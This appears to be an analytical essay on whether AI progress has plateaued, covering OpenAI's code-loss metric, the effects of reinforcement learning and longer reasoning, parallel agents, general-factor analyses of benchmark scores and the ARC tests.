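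The change to o200k cannot explain the fall in 2026, because it came two years earlier. A later tokenizer could account for the whole fall from 0.904 to 0.76 only if it split the same code into about 19% more tokens. That is unlikely, since developers have tended to move to larger vocabularies, which usually produce fewer tokens.

OpenAI admits that it holds out only a small amount of data. The resulting random error is probably too small to matter for the main trend. If the snapshot had 400 files, and the gap between two models varied from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average gap would have a standard error of 0.005. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would then be within random error, but the fall of more than 0.1 in 2026 would be too large to be chance. A small test set is a more serious problem if its contents are unusual, because all the models would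 then be measured on the same unrepresentative sample.

A company's code is a narrow sample of what people write. Developers have made programming one of their main products, and if they also put more code into pretraining, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text. A chart based on code could exaggerate the base models' general improvement. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki chose loss on code because it reflects the numbers OpenAI relies on most, and he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Measuring loss on recent fiction, court judgments or scientific papers would show whether it fell as steeply there.

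A model may also do better on the snapshot because its training data contained something similar. Copies of the code could have leaked into the data, although the GPT-4.5 team deliberately kept such text out. If the snapshot is recent, the code probably uses libraries and conventions that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4. A newer model would predict that code better partly because its training data covered them. Engineers may also have written some of the code with the help of earlier GPT models, which might make it unusually easy for OpenAI's later models to predict.

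Microsoft's MAI-2 Base provides a partial check. Its loss on the same test set was 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code, so a leak is unlikely to explain its result. MAI-2 Base's loss is about 60% of the way from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76, which is good evidence that a large part of the fall is real. The result does less to rule out newer training data or a greater emphasis on code as causes, because MAI-2 Base could have benefited from both. Its tokenizer may also differ from OpenAI's.

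These problems make the size of the 2026 improvement uncertain, but they are unlikely to have created it. The supposed plateau is more doubtful, because an uncorrected change of tokenizer could have hidden real progress at its start, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Which abilities came at which loss

Pachocki argues that the loss matters because new abilities appeared as it fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning. Once the loss fell below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

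Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. According to Free Press Journal, after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which is about the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. He says OpenAI does not know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

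These associations are weaker than the exam-question threshold, which Du's team found by training models of several sizes and testing them throughout training. They are weaker because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, using released products that also differed in their post-training. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. A low loss may have been necessary for solving open problems in mathematics, but OpenAI's record cannot show that it was sufficient. Nobody forecast the thresholds, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known them in advance. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point in response to the chart.

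Other companies' models could provide a proper test of the threshold. If it is real, another developer's base model that reaches a loss of 0.76 on the same code should begin to solve open problems after similar post-training, and one at 0.82 should mostly fail. If the first model failed or the second succeeded, the match between loss and mathematical ability would look more like a result of OpenAI's training methods.

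### What loss leaves out

Even a perfectly measured loss is an incomplete guide to a model's ability. Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not correspond directly to the tasks people care about and does not reflect improvements made outside pretraining.

Google DeepMind researchers point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low loss doesn't make a model accurate either. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was correct. If the held-out code contains a programmer's mistake, the model with the lowest loss on that passage is the one that gave the mistake the highest probability. Such cases may be a small share of the total, but a good deal of the last improvements in loss could come from learning human habits and errors.

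A flattening loss curve is also hard to interpret because the irreducible loss is unknown. If it were 0.60 on OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.91 to 0.87 would remove 13% of the reducible loss, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.72 would remove 25%. Pachocki warns that progress will appear to slow as models approach this floor, even though each small gain may then bring a larger increase in intelligence. Someone who saw the curve flatten at 0.65 could not tell from the curve alone whether further pretraining would add little or was producing its most valuable improvements.

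PYMNTS reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supports OpenAI's initiative but says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz thinks this matters less for now, because the most useful information is how loss changes from one model to the next within a company.

Kaplan raises the problem of manipulation, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits defined partly by perplexity, and a company close to such a limit would have a reason to make its loss look higher than it is. It could leave material resembling the evaluation text out of pretraining and add it afterwards. The published loss would then level off while the finished products kept improving. OpenAI's figures up to November 2026 came before any such agreement, so this incentive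 did not affect them, but outsiders with access to the models may need to check future figures.

### Failure, pause or artefact?

The flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 was mainly a pause in scaling. OpenAI released only one model in that period that was clearly much larger than GPT-4, and its loss was lower by about as much as the scaling laws predict. The company then went back to smaller base models and focused on post-training. When it resumed improving its base models in 2026, loss fell well below the apparent plateau. The change of tokenizer may have made the pause look longer or flatter than it was.

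It is harder to say why OpenAI paused. A shortage of chips and the rapid gains from reasoning training both gave it reasons to put off a larger pretraining run. GPT-4.5, which was expensive and improved only modestly, may also have discouraged it. In that case, OpenAI paused partly because it judged that more pretraining was not worth the money at the time, even though loss was still falling. OpenAI's loss figures aren't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered, because they don't include what each model cost or what the company expected to earn from it.

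Pretraining records from other companies would help show how typical this was. Kaplan's disclosure about the Sonnet models suggests that Anthropic had a similar flat stretch, but its models were also similar in size. A direct test of the scaling law would require the loss that each company predicted for each large model from smaller ones, the compute it used, and the loss that resulted. Neither company has published these figures.

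In early 2025, an outsider could have known that GPT-4.5 was only a partial step up in size, and that comparing it with o1 mixed the effects of pretraining with those of reasoning training. By September 2025, Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 had made it clear that the newest model was not a test of greater scale. Outsiders could therefore reject the claim that OpenAI had shown pretraining to be exhausted, but they could not predict the fall in 2026, because they did not know GPT-4.5's loss or what OpenAI's researchers were working on. They could conclude only that OpenAI had stopped increasing pretraining compute, so its recent products were little evidence of what a larger run would do.

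## What reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and teams of agents add

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their base models had almost the same loss, so most of that gap must have come from post-training. If post-training only brings out what a base model could already do, then the base model sets the limit, and "scaling one base model" still describes recent progress fairly well. If post-training creates new ability, the phrase leaves out part of the cause, and a flat pretraining curve is a poorer guide to where progress will end.

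### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Most research on this question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program marks the model's attempts at problems such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The program usually checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can still earn a reward.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

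### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning can solve problems their base models cannot. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

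Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning does better when it gets only one attempt at each problem, but the base model can solve more of the test if it has enough attempts.

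Yue's team found this pattern in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

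Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school maths problems it got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests. The team concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k at every number of attempts.

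Only the mathematics experiments started from true base models. In programming and image reasoning, the starting models had already been through some post-training.

### Evidence of new ability

Yue's team may have studied training runs that were too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the criticism that many studies stop after a few hundred steps. But short training can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 kept falling as Yue's runs went on.

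Pass@256 can also fall even as a model learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts, so more practice on it cannot raise pass@256. But that practice makes the model's answers less varied, which can eliminate rare successes on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

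Meanwhile, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, using a method that also learns from failures, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These gains are suggestive, but 256 failures do not prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

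Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, saw no narrowing in a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still think training only made the model favour its best existing solutions, partly because reasoning mistakes were no easier to detect from its internal activity after training than before. But their test had little room to show new ability, since the model could already solve almost every problem in 256 attempts.

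A better test requires knowing exactly what the model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, made this possible with an artificial language in which single letters expand into strings and strings contract back into letters. They pretrained a small transformer on these steps, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to shrink a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary steps don't fit within that limit, so the model needs shortcuts. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a".

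At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. The trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers checked the trained model's steps and found that it had learned valid shortcuts and was reusing them. They got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

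The difficulty in the artificial language comes from the 256-token limit. With more tokens, the base model might have solved the same problems with longer solutions. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of familiar steps, but it does not show that training can add a step the model lacks.

### Drawing out ability or creating it

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Errors compound over a long solution, so small improvements in skills the base model already has can let it solve problems it almost never solved before. If a problem takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of success is about 1 in 38,000 on a single attempt and less than 3% over 1,024 attempts. If training raises accuracy per step to 99%, the model succeeds on 37% of single attempts.

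Reinforcement learning helps less when a model lacks a method it needs. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment where some models learned to reason only forwards from the facts, some only backwards from the goal, and some in both directions. Reinforcement learning did not teach the one-directional models the method they lacked, and they levelled off at about 60% and 50% on harder problems. The models that knew both methods did better because they could learn which one suited each problem.

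To separate the two views, researchers could cut off a trained model's solution just before each crucial step and measure the probability the base model assigns to that step. If the probabilities are reasonably high, training has probably improved or combined existing skills. If they are all extremely low, and other prompts don't get the base model to produce the steps, the case for new ability is much stronger.

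Yue's team similarly measured the base model's perplexity on whole solutions from a trained model. The perplexity was low, which suggests that the base model could have written them. But the team tested only two problems, and because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can hide one important step that the base model would be very unlikely to produce. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.014 to the average loss.

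*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features inside the model whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clear by the end. The change may reflect a new ability, or training may have strengthened existing features that were too weak to detect.

For now, the evidence fits recombination better than either extreme. Post-training can turn unreliable skills into procedures that the base model would almost never complete, so "scaling one base model" doesn't fully describe recent progress. But most of the underlying skills seem to come from pretraining or from another model's solutions.

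### Predicting where reinforcement learning levels off

Reinforcement learning can also plateau. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute, but OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the gains from such increases using shorter runs. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

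They describe the pass rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. For example, a model might have a starting rate of 25%, a ceiling of 65%, a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1.

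| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Distance from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 45.0% | 20.0 points |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 13.3 points |
| 50,000 | 61.4% | 3.6 points |
| 100,000 | 63.1% | 1.9 points |

Researchers can estimate the ceiling before the model reaches it because the curve has already begun to bend. Khatri's team measured the pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress follows a different pattern, and fitted a curve to the rest. The fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and results stayed close to the forecast when they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling.

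The forecast depended on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to results from the same 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, and leaving out more of the early results cut this to 74%. The sigmoid was much more stable, but the team searched only for ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could never have returned 100%. The successful forecast also covered only a doubling of compute, so it is good evidence about the next doubling but weaker evidence about the effect of 100 times more training.

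The ceiling also depends on the training recipe and the base model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers raised it too, but slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and outperformed it with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who reaches a ceiling should therefore try a better recipe or a stronger base model before concluding that reinforcement learning can't bring further gains. The test problems resembled the training problems, so the curves are weak evidence about whether the model is becoming more general.

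### Longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers longer, so a higher score can reflect better training, more inference compute or both. Toby Ord has tried to separate the two effects and attributes most of the recent gains to inference compute.

One way to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers is to compare models at the same answer length. Suppose a model scores 40% with short answers before this training and 50% with equally short answers afterwards. With long answers, the trained model scores 75%. On this comparison, training added 10 points and length added 25. But if the model scored only 45% with long answers before training, one could equally say that length added 5 points and training added 30. There is no single correct split, because training also improves the model's use of the extra length.

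The distinction still matters for costs, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. An improvement that depends on very long answers may be worth the money for a difficult proof but too expensive for routine work.

Longer reasoning can also stop helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents (models that use tools over many steps) on search, programming, reasoning and other tasks. When an agent tried to finish, the researchers told it to keep working until it had used a set number of tokens. Accuracy often rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Agents sometimes abandoned correct answers as their record of earlier work grew. Neither summarising that record nor adding feedback from GPT-5 removed the plateau.

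Li's team gives a formal definition of a plateau. For each increase in the token budget, they calculate a cautious estimate of the gain:

C = d − z · s · √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here d is the average gain on the tested tasks, s is its standard error, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The last factor adjusts for testing n tasks from a collection of N. An increase in the token budget brings a significant gain if C is above zero, and the plateau is the budget reached by the last such increase. The team also describes the plateau as the first budget at which more tokens bring no significant gain. The two descriptions agree unless significant gains stop and later resume.

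Qwen3-235B was tested on 189 search tasks from a collection of 1,909. Increasing the tokens from 64,000 to 80,000, then 96,000 and 112,000, brought significant gains at each step. The increase to 128,000 did not, with a C of −0.045, so the plateau was at 112,000 tokens. This does not show that accuracy fell, because a gain too small to distinguish from chance would also have counted as a plateau.

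This verdict depends heavily on sample size. If the model's result changes between right and wrong on 20% of tasks from one budget to the next, a test of 189 tasks detects only gains above about 5 points. A test with four times as many tasks would detect gains above about 2 points. A model that improved by 3 points with each budget increase would therefore appear to have reached a plateau on the smaller test but not on the larger one.

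Step size can mislead in a similar way. Li's team says smaller steps locate the plateau more precisely, but if a 6-point gain from one large step is split into two 3-point gains, neither may be significant. Anyone using this definition should also test the total gain across several steps and report the smallest gain the test could have detected.

### Many agents working in parallel

A developer can also run many attempts at once. In tests by Li and colleagues, making four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by about half on average. But the agents often failed to recognise the correct answer, and GPT-5 was generally even worse at picking it out. Extra attempts are therefore most useful when a program can check the results.

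The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that large teams of agents mainly add speed. They can get through many separate problems quickly, but their ability to solve harder problems grows slowly and may level off. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps only as much as going from 10 to 100.

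Simple probability can produce this pattern. If agents work independently, a team's chance of success follows the formula for pass@k. If each agent has a 0.01% chance of solving a problem, a team of 100 succeeds about 1% of the time and a team of 10,000 about 63% of the time. A problem ten times harder needs about ten times as many agents for the same chance. If unsolved problems are spread evenly across these tenfold steps in difficulty, each tenfold increase in agents solves about the same number of new ones. Agents could do better than this by sharing ideas, but would do worse if they all made the same mistake.

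Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's use of AI in its own research. Each researcher's token use grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens. By contrast, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

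These figures measure different things. A shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments no matter how many agents a company runs, and better experiments could matter more than additional ones. OpenAI's figures are a good reason to doubt that research output rises in proportion to tokens, but they do not measure how well a team of agents solves a hard problem.

OpenAI's best-known use of a large team of agents was on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics that it claims to have solved. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for one agent. Without comparable runs by smaller teams, nobody can tell how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. Naam accepts that there is less experimental data than he would like and that new evidence could change his conclusion.

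The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, finds the argument persuasive but is unsure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving. The probabilities support his reservation, since if a better model raised each agent's chance of success from 0.01% to 1%, a team of 100 would do as well as the earlier team of 10,000.

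## Whether test scores reflect one general ability

A high score on one test shows that a model can do that test. It is evidence of general intelligence if scores on very different tests rise together because the tests draw on a shared ability, or if the model succeeds at tasks nobody could have prepared it for. Researchers have looked for a shared ability by comparing many models' scores across many tests. They have also designed puzzles that practice should help little with, to test whether models can succeed without preparation.

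### How researchers look for a common factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained the pattern. Researchers can look for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a person who has sat a set of exams:

1. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
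2. They put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, which is near 1 if the same models do well on both and near 0 if the two are unrelated.
4. They find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left.
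5. They work out how much of the total variation each component accounts for.

If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. With five tests, that is 20% if the tests are unrelated, 60% if r is 0.5 and 92% if r is 0.9. Factor analysis, a closely related method, also separates out the variation specific to each test.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, selected 591 reasonably distinct models from 3,862 in a public repository. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variation in the models' scores, while g typically explains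 40% to 50% in people.

The stronger factor doesn't mean that models are more general than people. Many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so their scores contained less random error than human test scores do. The tests were also more alike than those in a full set of human intelligence tests, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that a model has acquired.

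Other samples show similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

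The number of factors is less certain. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single factor that Ilić found with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that omit relevant abilities.

### Why scores might rise together

Test scores can share a common factor without reflecting a common ability. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so tests whose scores cover a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* explains. Suppose release date explains 60% of the variation in scores on each of five tests, and the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.6, and the first principal component accounts for 68% of the total variation.

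Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 models with complete scores on five tests. The first component explained 90% of the variation in scores, and still explained 77% after he subtracted the steady improvement over time from each test. So the component is not just a result of newer models being better.

Model size may also cause scores on different tasks to correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed open models' scores on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm, recommending films and tracking shuffled objects. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

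Kearns considers the single factor a stand-in for size. His statistical model, which includes size, replaces it with two main factors that explain 41% and 36% of the variance. But he got almost the same split without including size, just by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. The split therefore depends on how he converts scores into abilities, and doesn't show that size created the single factor.

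If model size causes the general factor in test scores, separate abilities are harder to measure, but this is what the scaling hypothesis predicts. A change that improves both sarcasm detection and object tracking is a general cause of ability, even if the model has no single faculty behind the two skills.

Studies of compute support this. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reduced models' benchmark scores to a few underlying measures of capability. Within a model family, these rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Zhang and colleagues found that three components explained about 95% of the variation across six benchmarks, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. The method partly guarantees this contrast because it makes the components uncorrelated, so if the first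 follows compute closely, the others cannot.

Their results on individual tests fit a single general ability less well. They estimated that the best of the latest models with 13 billion parameters could reach 94% on difficult mathematics problems but only 52% on a broad test of knowledge, up from 3% and 15% at the start of the period. Better training methods had brought small models close to the maximum in mathematics, while knowledge still depended heavily on model size.

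### One ability or many separate investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

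Epoch's data contain a hint that the link between different abilities may depend on what developers choose to work on. The first component explained about half the variation in scores. Models scored high on the second, which was only borderline significant, if they were good at working with software tools and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. An Epoch employee recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which had the five highest scores on that component. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the gains had apparently not carried over fully to mathematics.

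Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found similar exceptions to the predictions of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho's team chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledges that it cannot fully describe a model.

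Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised since reasoning models arrived. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He accepts that four models are too few to establish a change. With so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Older tests also separate models less well as scores approach the maximum, which can weaken correlations.

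He also removes the first component and finds that the remaining scores tend to move in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.24. When five tests count about equally towards the first component, subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to almost zero for each model, so their average correlation has to be close to −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation. Better evidence of specialisation is that two pairs of tests still rose together: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

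An experiment could distinguish the deep world from the contingent world better than more correlations could. Researchers could take several copies of one base model, give each the same amount of extra training in a different subject, and test every copy on all the subjects. Training in law would also improve chemistry scores in the deep world, whereas each copy would improve mostly in its own subject in the contingent world.

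Whether abilities are separate or share one cause affects how to interpret a plateau. If they are separate, mathematics scores could stop improving because a developer moved its money to programming, and would improve again when it moved the money back. If they share one cause, a plateau across unrelated tests would be a much stronger sign that the model family had stopped improving.

### Three versions of ARC

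Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has a different rule. *H-ARC* (LeGris and colleagues, 2024) found that at least one person could solve almost every public puzzle, though the average person solved about 64% of the harder set.

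Scaling pretraining barely raised scores on ARC-AGI at first. According to Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5%. An early version of o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much inference compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public practice set, but GPT-4o's score still shows that a large base model without heavy reasoning training was not enough to do well on the test. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%.

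ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the earlier test, but the rules in its puzzles interact or depend on context. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, and the average test-taker scored 60%. Models without reasoning training scored about 0%, and reasoning models scored in single digits. Less than a year later, Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

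Practice may explain part of that improvement. *ARC Prize 2025 Results and Analysis* describes a Gemini model that was given a puzzle as plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model correctly matched the numbers to ARC's colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. It could have learned the kinds of rules ARC's designers use without seeing the test puzzles themselves.

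ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. The scoring compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, so it measures speed of learning as well as success.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
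| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: 5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Models without reasoning training: about 0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.37% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on the three ARC tests are strong evidence against treating success on one of them as general intelligence. The model nearly mastered the first version and did well on the second, but failed almost completely at the third, which uses games that people could learn. Later models did much better on these games. ARC Prize measured 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

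Astra's 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which runs every company's model with the same software. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text the model can refer to while it works. The 37-point difference apparently came from better context management. In a long game, the context fills up with old moves and observations, so the software has to select what to keep, summarise or discard.

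OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The 62.7% score is better for that comparison, but the higher score is better evidence of what a complete system can do, provided OpenAI designed its features for long tasks in general and not for these games.

By Chollet's test, AI lacks general intelligence as long as people can still create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new version of ARC contained such tasks when it was released. The results no longer support the claim that systems built on language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems, but they do support the weaker claim that success on one kind of unfamiliar problem may not carry over to the next until developers have done more work. If the best models did well on a fourth version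 from the day of its release, that would be strong evidence against the weaker claim too.

### Uneven abilities

How models compare with people also depends heavily on the test. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places models and nine levels of human expertise on separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work with software tools and older question-answering tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and human experts 81.2%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On abstract puzzles, including the first two versions of ARC, the best models had probably passed the average person but not experts.

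These rankings are uncertain. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, so the researchers had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of ten runs, their method put the best models below the average person on puzzles. They also made their estimates just before Astra's release.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) make evenness across abilities part of the definition. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their scale divides human ability into ten parts, each worth 10 points.

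| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points gained between the two models, 13 came from mathematics and reasoning, the abilities that reasoning training targets. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, which required training on other kinds of input besides text. Little of the improvement can therefore be confidently credited to a larger text model.

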